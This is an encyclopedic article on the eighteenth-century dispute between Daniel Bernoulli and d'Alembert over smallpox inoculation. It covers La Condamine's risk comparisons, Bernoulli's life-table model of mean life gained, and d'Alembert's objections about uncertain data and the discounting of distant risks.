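# The Bernoulli–d'Alembert dispute over smallpox inoculation

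## Smallpox, inoculation and the idea of expectation before 1760

The Bernoulli–d'Alembert dispute was an eighteenth-century argument over whether an average benefit can justify accepting a risk of death. It concerned smallpox inoculation, or variolation, in which a person was deliberately infected with matter from a smallpox sore to cause a mild case and lasting immunity. In 1760 Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician who had trained as a physician, calculated that inoculating every newborn would add about three years to the average life. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, the French mathematician who edited the *Encyclopédie* with Denis Diderot, objected that an average does not show when people die.

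The decision usually fell to parents. A father who had his son inoculated exposed him to a small risk of death that month. If he refused, the boy might catch natural smallpox (smallpox caught in the ordinary way), which was far more likely to kill him but might come next winter, in forty years, or never. Advocates in the 1750s put the risk of death at about one in 300 for inoculation and about one in eight for natural smallpox.

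### The disease and the operation

Smallpox circulated constantly in Europe's large cities, and most people who lived long enough caught it. According to the historian Spadafora in *Mortality data, risk probability, and the psychology of assent in the enlightenment*, James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society in London, calculated in the 1720s that smallpox caused at least one death in fourteen. It killed a much larger share of those who caught it. Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Halifax, counted 636 deaths in 3,405 cases, which Tröhler, in *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies*, considers one of the first death rates in the debate. Jurin's tally reached 2,957 deaths in 18,089 cases, about one in six. Many survivors kept deep scars, and some lost their sight or hearing. More people died in epidemic years. The French geographer La Condamine, in *Mémoires sur l'inoculation de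 la petite vérole*, reports that Rome, where about 5,000 people died in an ordinary year, had lost nearly 2,000 to smallpox by the end of October 1754, with the epidemic not yet half over.

English surgeons began an inoculation with some days of light diet, a purge or two and perhaps a bleeding. The surgeon then made a cut in each upper arm, an inch long at most and barely through the skin, and laid in it a thread soaked in matter from a ripe pustule. He removed the thread after forty hours. Fever came on the sixth or seventh day and the spots a day or so later, and the cuts usually closed about three weeks after that. Chinese practitioners instead put powdered scabs up the nose on a plug of cotton, and Greek women in Constantinople pricked the skin with a needle.

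Contemporaries thought inoculated smallpox was mild because the cuts drained off most of the poison. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, point out that natural smallpox enters through the airways, whereas inoculation put the infection into the skin. Inoculated patients still had real smallpox, and opponents worried that they could pass it on. Hardly anyone then thought of eradicating the disease. Eriksen (2013), in *Cure or Protection?*, argues that for most of the century the aim was to bring people safely through an illness they could not expect to avoid, and this is why the debate was so often about which of two dangers to choose.

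The practice reached England from Turkey. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, wife of the English ambassador in Constantinople, had her young son inoculated there in 1718, and in 1721 the surgeon Charles Maitland inoculated her daughter in England. Physicians then tried the method on condemned prisoners from Newgate, who were spared execution for taking part. One of them, Elizabeth Harris, later nursed more than twenty smallpox patients without falling ill. In 1722 the Princess of Wales had two of her daughters inoculated, and the clergyman Edmund Massey preached that the operation was diabolical because only God had the right to inflict disease. Supporters of inoculation answered this charge in print for decades.

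### La Condamine's campaign in France

The French were reluctant to adopt inoculation. A thesis defended at the Paris medical faculty in December 1723 called it a crime, and although Voltaire praised the English practice in his *Philosophical Letters* of 1733–34, few people followed his advice. One reason, according to Eriksen, is that English physicians promoted the method themselves, while in France the local medical corporations controlled practice and mostly opposed it, leaving men of letters and foreign doctors to argue for it.

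Charles-Marie de La Condamine took up the cause on 24 April 1754, when he read a memoir on inoculation to a public meeting of the Paris Academy of Sciences. He had met inoculated children of European merchants in Constantinople, and had heard in South America of a missionary who saved his remaining parishioners by inoculating them. One contemporary called him the Don Quixote of inoculation. The memoir centres on an address to a father who hesitates because he does not want to gamble with his son's life. La Condamine replies that the father is gambling whichever way he decides, and that if religion and morals do not forbid inoculation, the question is "a matter of calculation".

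La Condamine supposes that one person in ten never catches smallpox and that one in seven of those who catch it dies. Of seventy children who are not inoculated, seven escape, sixty-three fall ill and nine die, a risk of rather more than one in eight. He compares this with one death in 376 inoculations and concludes that refusing is about fifty times as dangerous. He then deliberately weakens his case by supposing that natural smallpox kills only one patient in ten and inoculation as many as one in a hundred, and finds that refusing is still ten times as dangerous. Elsewhere he compares smallpox to a forced lottery in which everyone holds a ticket and some 1,400 fatal ones are drawn in Paris each year. He had no Paris count, so he took the London figure of one smallpox death in every fourteen deaths and applied it to the 20,000 or so people who died in Paris annually.

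Smallpox caused one death in fourteen, but La Condamine claimed that a child's risk of dying from it was roughly twice that. He justified the higher figure by considering competing risks, the several causes of death that act on the same people. Of 1,000 children born in London, 386 died of other complaints in their first year, and only about 500 were still alive by the age of four, when inoculation usually took place. He assigned all 72 smallpox deaths to those 500, which gives a risk of one in seven. The reasoning is sound in outline, but smallpox also killed younger children. To calculate the risk properly, he would have needed the number of smallpox deaths at each age, which nobody had collected.

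La Condamine's comparison also considers only the chance of death from each risk, not when death would occur. He was aware of this. He dismissed the apparent remoteness of natural smallpox as an illusion, and he considered a man who would have died of smallpox at fifty, after raising children and serving his country, but who instead dies of inoculation in childhood. His main answer was that inoculation, properly done, never kills, so the case cannot arise. He added that even if it could, the gap between the two risks was too wide for the timing to matter. The first answer was the least secure claim in the memoir, and d'Alembert would later contest a claim close to the second.

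The campaign attracted fashionable supporters but few patients. The chevalier de Chastellux, aged twenty-one, had himself inoculated in May 1755. That autumn, one of two sisters inoculated together in Paris died, and the practice stalled until the Duke of Orléans had his son and daughter inoculated in March 1756. When La Condamine read a second memoir in November 1758, he counted about 200 inoculations in France over four years. His list of families abroad included the Bernoullis of Basel, where Daniel's brother Johann had had three sons inoculated. La Condamine also wrote to Daniel Bernoulli, who had no children, and sent him figures on smallpox and the safety of inoculation.

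### How many people inoculation killed

Those figures disagreed widely. The following come from La Condamine's first memoir.

| Inoculations | Number | Deaths | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, early 1720s | 300 | 5 | 1 in 60 |
| Carolina, 1738 | 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 125 |
| Salisbury | 422 | 4 | about 1 in 105 |
| A London hospital and three practitioners | 1,809 | 6 | about 1 in 300 |
| John Ranby, surgeon to George II | 1,200 | 0 | none |

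He quotes a figure of one death in 91 from Jurin. But according to Spadafora, Jurin's running total by 1726 was 14 deaths among 724 people, or about one in 50.

Part of the spread reflects real differences in danger. The Boston inoculators worked during an epidemic and in great heat. They inoculated anyone from infants to people of seventy, including pregnant women, and some of their patients had probably caught smallpox already. Ranby picked the young and healthy. Skill, preparation and the virulence of the outbreak also varied.

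The rest comes from how deaths were counted. Critics blamed inoculation for every death in the thirty or forty days after it. La Condamine objected that in a city of 800,000 with 20,000 deaths a year, about one person in 320 dies in any six weeks, inoculated or not. His objection is fair for the Boston figures but poor for the later ones, because a surgeon who accepts only robust patients should lose far fewer than one in 320 of them to other causes.

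Selection also distorted the other side of the comparison. Isaac Massey, apothecary to a London school, complained in 1723 that Jurin was comparing healthy, well-nursed inoculation patients with a general population that included many people who were poor or already sick. Massey reckoned that natural smallpox killed only about one in 42 comparable patients. His adjustments were rough, but no one in the period ran the comparison that would have answered him. La Condamine proposed one, a hospital trial in which a hundred volunteers would be inoculated and a hundred natural cases of the same age treated alongside them.

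La Condamine pooled more than six thousand inoculations to get an overall rate of one death in 376. A correspondent, Matthew Maty, showed him that he had counted some of Ranby's patients twice, but La Condamine kept the figure, arguing that later successes made up the difference. In argument he usually used one in 300, a round number between the extremes. Bernoulli was later more cautious and allowed for one death in 200.

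### Expectation and the St Petersburg game

The standard way to compare gambles was by their expectation, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A ticket that pays 12 livres if a die shows a six and nothing otherwise has an expectation of 12 × 1/6, or 2 livres. Someone who buys thousands of these tickets will receive an average of very close to 2 livres per ticket, so mathematicians treated 2 livres as the fair price of a single one.

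In 1713 Daniel's cousin Nicolas Bernoulli sent the French mathematician Montmort a problem that was hard to reconcile with this rule. In its usual form, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays 1 livre, on the second 2, on the third 4, and so on, doubling each time. The first possibility contributes 1/2 × 1 to the expectation, the second 1/4 × 2, and the third 1/8 × 4. Each adds half a livre and the series never ends, so the expectation is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay more than a few livres to play.

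Daniel Bernoulli published his solution in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg Academy, which gave the game its name. He proposed that people value money by its usefulness to them, and that each added unit is worth less to someone who already has more. If the worth of a small gain is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, total worth grows as the logarithm of wealth, and the enormous but improbable prizes count for much less. By this rule, a player with no other money should value the game at 2 livres, and one with 1,000 livres at about 6. The rule also accounts for what economists now call risk aversion, the preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same expectation.

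D'Alembert discussed the same game in 1754, in the *Encyclopédie* article on heads or tails. He agreed that a poor man risks more than a rich one in a nominally fair bet, but as Spadafora shows, he thought personal circumstances varied too much to put into a formula. The article did not help his reputation as a probabilist, because it gave the chance of at least one head in two tosses as 2/3 instead of 3/4, an error that the online guide *Jean Le Rond d'Alembert on Probability and Statistics* calls famous. Six years before the quarrel over smallpox, he and Bernoulli already agreed that expectation alone can misstate a gamble's value, but disagreed about whether mathematics could correct the problem.

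### Life tables, mean life and median life

Expectation can be calculated for years of life as well as for money in a lottery. The calculation uses a life table, which lists how many people out of a starting group are still alive at each age. The mean life, or life expectancy, is the total number of years the group will live divided by the number of people at the start. Bernoulli used the life table that the astronomer Edmond Halley had drawn up from records in the city of Breslau.

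The median life is the age by which half the group has died, and it can be far from the mean. If five people die at the ages of 1, 2, 10, 50 and 67, their mean life is 26 years and their median life is 10. Eighteenth-century populations showed a similar gap because so many people died in infancy. For newborns in Halley's table, Dietz and Heesterbeek give a mean of 26 years and 7 months and a median of about eleven and a half years. A child who reached five could expect over 14 more years of life than a newborn could. In the French tables that La Condamine consulted, little more than half of all children were alive at four, so the median was even lower. The same table can therefore give two very different figures for how long a newborn will "typically" live, and d'Alembert would later make use of this difference.

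### The exchange of 1760 and what followed

Bernoulli stayed in Basel while others presented his work in Paris. Dietz and Heesterbeek establish from the Academy's minutes that the astronomer Lalande read it at a public session on 16 April 1760, and that La Condamine began reading the full memoir to a closed session on 30 April. A short version without the mathematics appeared in the *Mercure de France* in June. D'Alembert delivered his criticism at a public session on 12 November 1760 and printed it in 1761, in the second volume of his *Opuscules mathématiques*. Bernoulli's memoir was not printed until 1766, with some replies he had added the year before, so readers outside the Academy could read the detailed criticism five years before the full memoir. Bernoulli complained to the mathematician Leonhard Euler in 1768 that his manuscript should have been sacred until publication. D'Alembert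 returned to the subject in 1767, in an essay for general readers, and again in 1768, in two volumes of the *Opuscules*.

The argument did not settle French practice. In June 1763, during an outbreak that some people blamed on inoculation, the Parlement of Paris, the chief law court, temporarily restricted the practice and asked the faculties of medicine and theology for their opinions. The physicians quarrelled for five years and in 1768 arrived at what Spadafora calls "quasi-toleration". Louis XV's death from smallpox in 1774 had more effect. His successor, Louis XVI, and one of the new king's brothers then had themselves inoculated.

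In 1796 the English physician Edward Jenner began using matter from cowpox, a much milder disease, and this method, vaccination, gradually replaced smallpox inoculation. In 1806 the French statistician Duvillard reworked Bernoulli's problem to measure the benefit of the vaccine.

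## Bernoulli's case that inoculation lengthens the average life

La Condamine had compared the chance of dying of smallpox with the chance of dying of inoculation. Bernoulli wanted to know how many more people would be alive at each age if smallpox killed nobody. He needed the number of smallpox deaths at each age, which La Condamine had lacked, so he calculated it from a life table and two assumptions. Sally Blower, a mathematical modeler of disease, republished his memoir in English in 2004 as *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*. According to Daw's *Smallpox and the double decrement table* (1979), the memoir contains the first double decrement life table, which splits the deaths at each age between one cause and all the others.

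### The two assumptions

Bernoulli assumes that each year smallpox attacks one in n of the people who have not yet had it, and that it kills one in m of those it attacks. He takes both rates to be the same at every age and sets n and m at 8. A person who has not had smallpox therefore has one chance in 64 of dying of it in any year. He also assumes that anyone who recovers is immune for life.

Bernoulli based his case fatality of one in eight on observation. Most estimates were one in seven or one in eight, and he chose the lower to avoid being accused of exaggerating the danger. Some epidemics killed more than a third of those who caught the disease and others one in forty. A respected doctor in Basel told Bernoulli that scarcely one patient in twenty had died in the epidemic there. Bernoulli concluded that the danger depended more on the epidemic than on the patient's constitution. This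 favoured inoculation, because a surgeon could wait for a quiet period.

Bernoulli had no direct figures for the yearly risk of catching smallpox and settled on one in eight "after some thought". He also assumed that smallpox kills one in eight of those who catch it. With these rates, smallpox kills 98 of his 1,300 newborns by the age of 24, close to the one death in thirteen that he found in the mortality lists. This agreement supports the two rates taken together, but it does not show that either is constant across ages. Bernoulli thought it very probable that the risk of infection was constant up to the age of sixteen or twenty. He also believed that no doctor would call smallpox more or less dangerous to people under twenty merely because of their age.

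### How many people have not yet had smallpox

Bernoulli follows a group of people born on the same day. At age x, P of them are alive, and s of those have not had smallpox. During a very short time dx, the number s falls for two reasons:

- Smallpox attacks s dx/n people, of whom s dx/(mn) die.
- Other diseases also kill some of them. Deaths from all causes number −dP (the minus sign is there because P is falling), so other diseases account for −dP − s dx/(mn). Bernoulli assumes that these deaths fall equally on people who have and have not had smallpox, so a share s/P of them comes out of s.

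Adding the two losses gives

−ds = s dx/n + (s/P)(−dP − s dx/(mn)).

The equation becomes much simpler if q stands for the ratio P/s. Other diseases reduce P and s in the same proportion, so they do not affect q and drop out of the calculation:

dq/dx = (mq − 1)/(mn).

At birth nobody has had smallpox, so q = 1. The solution is then mq − 1 = (m − 1)e^(x/n), where e is about 2.718. Replacing q with P/s gives Bernoulli's formula:

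s = mP / ((m − 1)e^(x/n) + 1).

At age 16, for example, Halley's table has 622 people alive out of 1,300 births. With m and n both equal to 8, x/n is 2 and e² is about 7.39. The formula gives (8 × 622) / (7 × 7.39 + 1), or about 94 people who have never had smallpox. The other 528 have had it and recovered.

Once Bernoulli knew s, the number of children at each birthday who had not had smallpox, he could calculate the missing smallpox deaths. This number falls from 1,300 at birth to 896 at age one, an average of 1,098 over the year. One-eighth of these, 137, catch smallpox, and one-eighth of the 137, about 17, die. The 1,300 births were an estimate, because Halley's table began with 1,000 children aged one. Bernoulli chose a figure between the 1,238 proposed by the German demographer Süssmilch and the 1,368 implied by French figures.

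### Removing smallpox from the life table

To work out how many people would survive without smallpox, Bernoulli kept the death rate from other causes unchanged and applied it to the larger group. Simply adding the smallpox deaths back to the number of survivors would have ignored that some of the people saved would soon die of something else. Without smallpox, 1,017 children instead of 1,000 reach their first birthday. In the ordinary table, other diseases kill 133 of the 1,000 during the next year, so they kill about 135 of the 1,017, and just under 882 reach the age of two. Bernoulli repeated this for each year to produce his second table, from which the following figures come.

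| Age | Alive with smallpox | Alive without smallpox | Gain | Gain as a share of those alive with smallpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,017 | 17 | 2% |
| 5 | 732 | 780 | 48 | 7% |
| 10 | 661 | 728 | 67 | 10% |
| 16 | 622 | 700 | 78 | 13% |
| 20 | 598 | 678 | 80 | 13% |
| 25 | 565 | 644 | 79 | 14% |

The gain in survivors peaks at about 80 just after the age of twenty and then shrinks, because everyone eventually dies, but as a proportion of survivors it keeps rising towards one-seventh. By adulthood nearly everyone has had smallpox, which has killed one in eight of them, so for every seven people alive there would be eight without smallpox. Bernoulli used this ratio to extend the table beyond the age of 25.

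Bernoulli calculated the mean life by adding up the survivors at every age, counting only half of the newborns because those who die within a year live about half of it on average. This gives 34,605 total years of life with smallpox and 38,706 without. Divided among 1,300 newborns, the mean life is 26 years 7 months with smallpox and 29 years 9 months without it. The median life rises far more, from 11 years 5 months to 24 years 3 months, because few people in Halley's table die between those two ages, so a modest increase in survivors moves the median by nearly thirteen years.

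### The price of inoculation

Bernoulli calculated these figures as if inoculation were harmless. He then supposed that it kills one newborn in N, which reduces every later number in the smallpox-free table, and therefore the mean life, by a fraction 1/N. At one death in 200, which he considered the worst case, the mean life is still 29 years 7 months. The risk shortens the mean life by less than two months, while eliminating smallpox lengthens it by more than three years.

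He then asked how dangerous inoculation would have to be to cancel the benefit. The two totals are equal when

38,706 × (N − 1)/N = 34,605,

which gives N = 38,706/4,101, or about 9.4. On this measure, inoculating newborns does more good than harm as long as it kills fewer than about one in 9.4 of them.

The limit is below one in eight, the case fatality of natural smallpox, because smallpox victims usually live for some years before they catch the disease, whereas a newborn killed by inoculation loses a whole life. In his article for the *Mercure de France*, *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation* (1760), Bernoulli uses a shortcut to get almost the same answer. He imagines that smallpox strikes every child at the age of four or five and kills one in eight. Those who die have already lived about one-seventh of a mean life, so the loss is six-sevenths of one-eighth, or 3/28, about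 one in 9.3.

Bernoulli went further and claimed that society would benefit even at the break-even risk, where the mean life is the same with or without inoculation. Inoculation would then kill 138 of the 1,300 newborns at once, leaving 909 children alive at age one instead of 1,000. The gap narrows as smallpox kills children in the uninoculated group. By fifteen the two groups are practically equal, at 630 and 628, and at 25 the inoculated group is ahead by 576 to 565. The losses fall on what Bernoulli calls "children useless to the State" and the gains on adults. In his starker example, 1,000 children live a total of 20,000 years, a mean of twenty years each. If all of them die at twenty, humanity soon becomes extinct, but if half die in the cradle and half live to forty, the population may flourish.

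### Which years of life count

This argument depends on more than the mean life, which counts a year of infancy the same as a year at age thirty. Before introducing his second table, Bernoulli asks, "Are all the years of life equally valuable?" He does not answer, and says only that any estimate must begin with the number of survivors at each age. He weights all years equally when he calculates the mean life, but gives adult years more weight when he defends the break-even risk.

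His idea of "civil birth" makes the same preference explicit. He defines it as a person's entry into the seventeenth year, when people begin to work and have children. He estimates that France has 175,000 civil births a year and would have 200,000 without smallpox. This gain of 25,000 is too high by his own table, where the number alive at sixteen rises from 622 to 700, which would give France about 22,000 more civil births. He used the ratio of eight to seven, which applies only at later ages.

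The *Mercure* article expresses the State's interest in monetary terms. With 18 million inhabitants and royal revenues of 360 million livres, each additional subject was worth about 20 livres a year to the king. Children under sixteen contributed almost nothing, so when a child died, society lost everything it had spent on them. Bernoulli wrote that, if only society's interest mattered, it would be better for those who were going to die before sixteen never to have been born. He also thought that humanity required people to preserve life at every age, even if smallpox attacked only the old.

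In the same article, Bernoulli divides all mortality into fourteen equally deadly classes of disease and imagines an inoculation for each that kills one person in a hundred. Since the fourteen choices are alike, he argues, people should accept all of them or none. If they accept all of them, about 87 in 100 survive (0.99^14). The other 13 are only about half the number that disease normally kills in the first year of life, and the survivors stay healthy into extreme old age. He concludes that anyone who would accept all fourteen should accept inoculation against smallpox, the only one that exists.

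The comparison makes a small risk look reasonable, but the fourteen inoculations would not be equally beneficial. A person protected only against smallpox could still die of the other thirteen kinds of disease, while the last inoculation would free its recipient from fatal disease altogether. Someone could therefore consistently want all fourteen and still hesitate over the first.

Bernoulli also replied to the complaint that inoculation was wasted on people who would never catch smallpox. He pointed out that it was equally unnecessary for the six out of seven smallpox patients who would have recovered anyway, and that nobody could tell in advance who they were. He answered the fear that inoculated patients would spread smallpox with another calculation, which Blower summarizes. Universal inoculation would cause thirteen infections for every eight natural ones, but he assumed that each would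 be thirteen times milder and four times less contagious. On those assumptions, natural smallpox was 32 times as great a source of infection as inoculation.

Bernoulli wanted children inoculated soon after birth. According to his first table, smallpox has killed half of its eventual victims by the age of four and a half, so the English custom of waiting until about five gave up much of the benefit. He allowed that inoculation could wait until the first birthday if doctors found that infants seldom caught smallpox before then. He concluded that both princes and fathers had an interest in inoculation, although nearly all of his argument had been about the State. D'Alembert would insist on separating the two interests.

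### D'Alembert's objection to the data

D'Alembert's best-known objection concerns the timing of the risk and the benefit, but he also attacked the figures. He called the two constant rates "absolutely gratuitous". He doubted that smallpox attacked one in eight at every age, and doubted even more that it killed one in eight of its victims at every age. He also asked whether inoculation was equally dangerous for everyone. He conceded that exact tables would eventually remove these difficulties.

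He found one consequence of the constant rates implausible: in Bernoulli's table, smallpox causes two deaths in the ninth year of life for every three from all other diseases. Trembley agreed that this seemed rather high in *Recherches sur la mortalité de la petite vérole*, read to the Berlin Academy in 1796. But when the mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert combined smallpox deaths recorded at The Hague with a general life table, he got 58 smallpox deaths and 87 others for that year of life, exactly two to three.

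D'Alembert also proposed a method that needs neither of Bernoulli's rates. It uses only the number of deaths at each age and their causes. For each short period, the calculator divides the smallpox deaths by the number of people alive, which gives the death rate from smallpox. Adding up these rates from birth to age x gives a total R, and the number who would be alive without smallpox is then

P × e^R.

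Smallpox and other diseases each remove a fraction of the living in each period, so multiplying the survivors by e^R reverses the part that smallpox removed. In Bernoulli's first year, smallpox kills 17.1 children out of an average of 1,150 alive, so R is about 0.0149 and the 1,000 survivors become 1,015. Bernoulli's exact formula also gives 1,015, and his year-by-year approximation gives 1,017. The two methods agree if the smallpox deaths are the same, but Bernoulli calculates those deaths from assumed rates, while d'Alembert requires records.

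Those records hardly existed, and Trembley knew of nobody, including d'Alembert, who had applied the method. The historian Todhunter still considered it impractical in 1865. But Seal (1977), in *Multiple decrements or competing risks*, points out that Laplace had already explained in 1812 how to approximate the rates, by dividing the smallpox deaths at each age by the number of people alive around that age. Bernoulli seems never to have considered the method seriously. In his letter of complaint to Euler, he called d'Alembert's criticisms all equally ridiculous and said he had resolved to read nothing more by him.

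### What Lambert, Trembley and Duvillard found

Lambert took up the problem in a 1772 essay, which appears in English in Daw, *Johann Heinrich Lambert (1728–1777)*. He had the ages at death of 1,455 people who died of smallpox at The Hague over fifteen years. The deaths peaked in the fourth year of life, and only 129 came after the tenth. By removing smallpox deaths from his general life table, he found that 6,063 people instead of 5,396 would reach fifty, a gain of about 12 per cent, compared with the 14 per cent that Bernoulli expected for adults. This calculation used only deaths by age and cause, so it was in effect a practical version of d'Alembert's method.

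Lambert then tried to find the separate risks of catching smallpox and of dying from it. A doctor in Winterthur had recorded 72 cases, in which seven of the 22 children under three died but only two of the 32 aged four to six. These were far too few cases to establish the risks, so Lambert made up a plausible number of cases for each age and presented the result only as an example. Trembley had the same data on deaths in The Hague and estimated the two risks by trial and error, but his results hardly resemble Lambert's.

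| Year of life | Risk of catching smallpox, Lambert | Risk of catching smallpox, Trembley | Case fatality, Lambert | Case fatality, Trembley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 39 | 1 in 5.5 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 16.5 |
| 4th | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7.5 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4.6 |
| 7th | 1 in 4 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 5.5 |
| 10th | 1 in 13 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 16 |

Death records alone cannot show whether smallpox killed few children of a certain age because few caught it or because most recovered. Dietz and Heesterbeek explain that the records give two sets of figures, smallpox deaths and other deaths at each age, while Bernoulli's model needs three: the risk of infection, the case fatality and the death rate from other causes. They criticize Lambert for assuming that the risk of infection and the case fatality vary with age in the same way. He made this assumption in a second table, but he preferred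 the one based on his invented cases.

Trembley trusted a larger set of records from Berlin more, which covered 6,705 smallpox deaths over seventeen years. He concluded from them that the yearly risk of infection was almost constant, at slightly more than one in six, and that Bernoulli had been nearly right about it. The case fatality, however, ranged from one in 5.5 in the fourth year of life to one in 120 in the eleventh and one in 133 in the twenty-fifth. He therefore called Bernoulli's second assumption inadmissible. Trembley later withdrew his own method as "worth absolutely nothing" and apologized to his readers. In 1806 Duvillard avoided the problem by assuming a constant risk of infection, which let him estimate the case fatality from the deaths.

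Dietz and Heesterbeek also used observations from Verona of the share of smallpox patients who died at each age. That share was high in small children, lowest at around fifteen and higher again in adults. When they combined it with the deaths at The Hague, they found that the risk of infection rose to a peak at about age seven. D'Alembert was therefore right that both the risk of infection and the risk of dying from it varied with age.

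This did less damage to Bernoulli's result than it might seem. Dietz and Heesterbeek show that the mean life without smallpox is

L × (1 − cu)/(1 − c),

where L is the mean life with smallpox, u is the share of living people who have not had it, and c is an average case fatality that gives more weight to ages at which victims have more life left to lose. For Bernoulli's figures L is 26.6 years, u is 19 per cent and c is one-eighth, and the formula gives 29 years 8 months. Variation with age matters only as far as it changes these averages. The overall level of the case fatality matters much more. If it were one in twenty, as the doctor in Basel reported, and the other figures stayed the same, the gain would be little more than one year and the break-even risk about one in 24. An inoculation that killed one in 200 would still lengthen the average life.

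Dietz and Heesterbeek consider d'Alembert's method more widely applicable than Bernoulli's for calculating survival without a particular disease, because it does not require survivors to become immune. In the twentieth century the statistician Karn used it for cancer, tuberculosis and heart disease. Dietz and Heesterbeek find Bernoulli's model more useful for understanding an infection, because it relates deaths to the number of people who catch the disease and the number still at risk. In an addition of 1765, Bernoulli used it to answer d'Alembert's question of how many living people had never had smallpox, which d'Alembert had put at a quarter at most. Bernoulli reasoned that if one death in thirteen is from smallpox, and smallpox kills one in 64 of those still at risk each year, then the number at risk is 64/13 times the yearly deaths. With one person in 32 dying each year, that comes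 to two-thirteenths of the population, or about 107,000 people in Paris.

Both methods assume that people saved from smallpox would die of other causes at the same rate as everyone else. Lambert already suspected that children who caught smallpox easily were also more vulnerable to other fatal diseases. If so, some of those saved would have died soon afterwards, and both methods overstate the years of life gained.

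## D'Alembert's case that an average leaves out when people die

D'Alembert expected better records to settle his objections to Bernoulli's rates, but no records could settle the other objection he set out in his memoir of November 1760, *Sur l'application du calcul des probabilités à l'inoculation de la petite vérole*. The printed version adds notes longer than the memoir. He wanted to show that nobody had yet calculated the benefit of inoculation properly, but that this was no reason to ban it.

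### The month-for-month comparison

Advocates of inoculation reasoned that natural smallpox kills about one in seven of those who reach the age of four, while inoculation kills only one in 300, so waiting is 40 to 50 times as dangerous. D'Alembert accepts both figures for the sake of argument and imagines an opponent's reply. Inoculated people face their whole risk within a month at most, while the risk of natural smallpox is spread over a lifetime. The opponent therefore insists on comparing the two risks over the same length of time.

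One of the notes gives the arithmetic, assuming that people can catch smallpox from age 5 to 65 and that the same number die of it each year. A risk of one in seven over 60 years comes to 1 in 420 a year, or 1 in 5,040 a month. The 1 in 300 risk from inoculation is about 17 times that monthly risk. If the danger of inoculation lasts only a fortnight, and smallpox kills one person in twenty, as in Basel, the ratio rises to 96.

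The opponent's conclusion holds even if deaths are not spread evenly. If deaths decline steadily from a peak at age five to nothing at sixty-five, the risk in the first month is still only about 1 in 2,560. Bernoulli's rate of one death a year among every 64 people who have not had smallpox gives a risk of 1 in 768 a month. The opponent can therefore say that inoculation is more dangerous than waiting in every month of life, and that it is always wiser to wait.

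D'Alembert attributes this argument to "the adversaries of inoculation", though some modern accounts present it as his own view. When he reprinted the passage in 1767, in the fifth volume of his *Mélanges de littérature, d'histoire, et de philosophie*, he put their speech in quotation marks. He grants that the argument looks plausible and then rejects it. Inoculated people who survive the month have finished with the risk, while those who wait face it again the next month, and it may even grow until they reach a certain age. The opponents count the risk for only one month, but someone who waits from age 5 to 65 runs it 720 times, and 720 × 1/5,040 is the original one in seven.

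### Adding up distant risks

D'Alembert's own argument starts from this reply. To judge inoculation fairly, a person must add up the risks of natural smallpox in all the months to come, but he argues that a distant risk counts for less than an immediate one. A five-year-old who may die of smallpox at forty will first have lived another 35 years, including the best ones. The danger is also less certain and less frightening at that distance. D'Alembert asks by what law a risk diminishes as it becomes more distant, and says the problem seems insoluble to him. Even if someone solved it, he thinks the answer would probably differ from person to person.

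Economists now call this kind of reduction discounting. In the *Mélanges* d'Alembert explains where it would enter the calculation. For each future age, the calculator multiplies three numbers:

- the risk that a person of that age will catch smallpox and die of it, which nobody knew with any accuracy;
- the probability of still being alive at that age, which life tables supplied;
- a weight for the distance of the danger, which nobody knew how to set.

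The sum of these products is the total risk of waiting. D'Alembert could fix the weight only for the nearest and most distant risks. A risk within the next two weeks or month counts almost in full, while a risk at the age of 100, which he took as the limit of human life, counts for nothing because the person would die then anyway. In between, the weight depends on the person's age, family and temperament. He imagines someone who learns that smallpox will kill him in twenty years unless he is inoculated. That person might value the twenty certain years so highly that inoculation would be a bad choice, even if it killed only one in 500 and guaranteed the survivors forty years or more.

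Part of this objection applies to La Condamine, who counted only deaths, but not to Bernoulli, who counted years of life and so already gave less weight to a later death. Bernoulli did, however, give years in the distant future the same weight as nearer ones.

### The man of thirty

D'Alembert gives the example of a man of thirty who can expect to live another 30 years without inoculation and another 34 with it. Bernoulli had found a gain of about four years for children of five, and d'Alembert assumes that it is much the same at thirty. He also uses Bernoulli's figure of 1 in 200 for the risk of dying from inoculation. He says the man should do more than compare 34 years with 30. The man should weigh a 1 in 200 risk of dying within a month, while he is young and healthy, against four more years that begin at about sixty, when he will be much less able to enjoy them.

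By 1767 d'Alembert had worked out the figures more carefully. A man of thirty who has not had smallpox can expect to live another 24 years and 4 months if he waits, and 27 years if he is inoculated. He gains only 2 years and 8 months, after the age of 54. The 27 years already allow for deaths from inoculation, so Bernoulli had not overlooked them. D'Alembert objected that a small deduction from an average does not adequately represent the chance of dying this month.

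D'Alembert compares the man to a gambler who takes one chance in 200 of losing his entire fortune today. The gambler hopes to add an unknown and rather small sum to it many years later, when extra money will give him much less pleasure. D'Alembert argues that one can use the rules of probability to compare an immediate risk with an immediate gain, but not with a gain that loses value at an unknown rate the further off it is.

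Nobody has to play cards, but a father gambles whether or not he has his child inoculated, as La Condamine had said. D'Alembert answered this kind of objection in 1767 by imagining a gambler forced to choose between the 1 in 200 risk of ruin and giving up the later gain. He asked whether anyone could blame the gambler for hesitating. He thought many people, especially mothers, already reasoned this way without spelling it out. They knew inoculation could kill within a month, but not when smallpox would strike, if it ever did. He called their habit of enjoying the present and worrying little about the future "half good, half bad" as logic, and did not expect people to give it up.

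### A formula with unknown corrections

In note G, d'Alembert puts the comparison into symbols. A person who can expect to live a more years takes one chance in n of losing them all, so the expected loss is

a/n years.

In exchange, the person gains c years at the end of life. For the man of thirty, the loss a/n is 30/200, or 0.15 years (about eight weeks), and the gain is four years.

D'Alembert accepts this comparison only if everything else is equal, and he thinks it needs two corrections. The loss a/n should count for more because the person runs the whole risk within a month, and the gain c should count for less because those years come late and bring the infirmities of old age. He knows no rule for either correction and says people can only guess.

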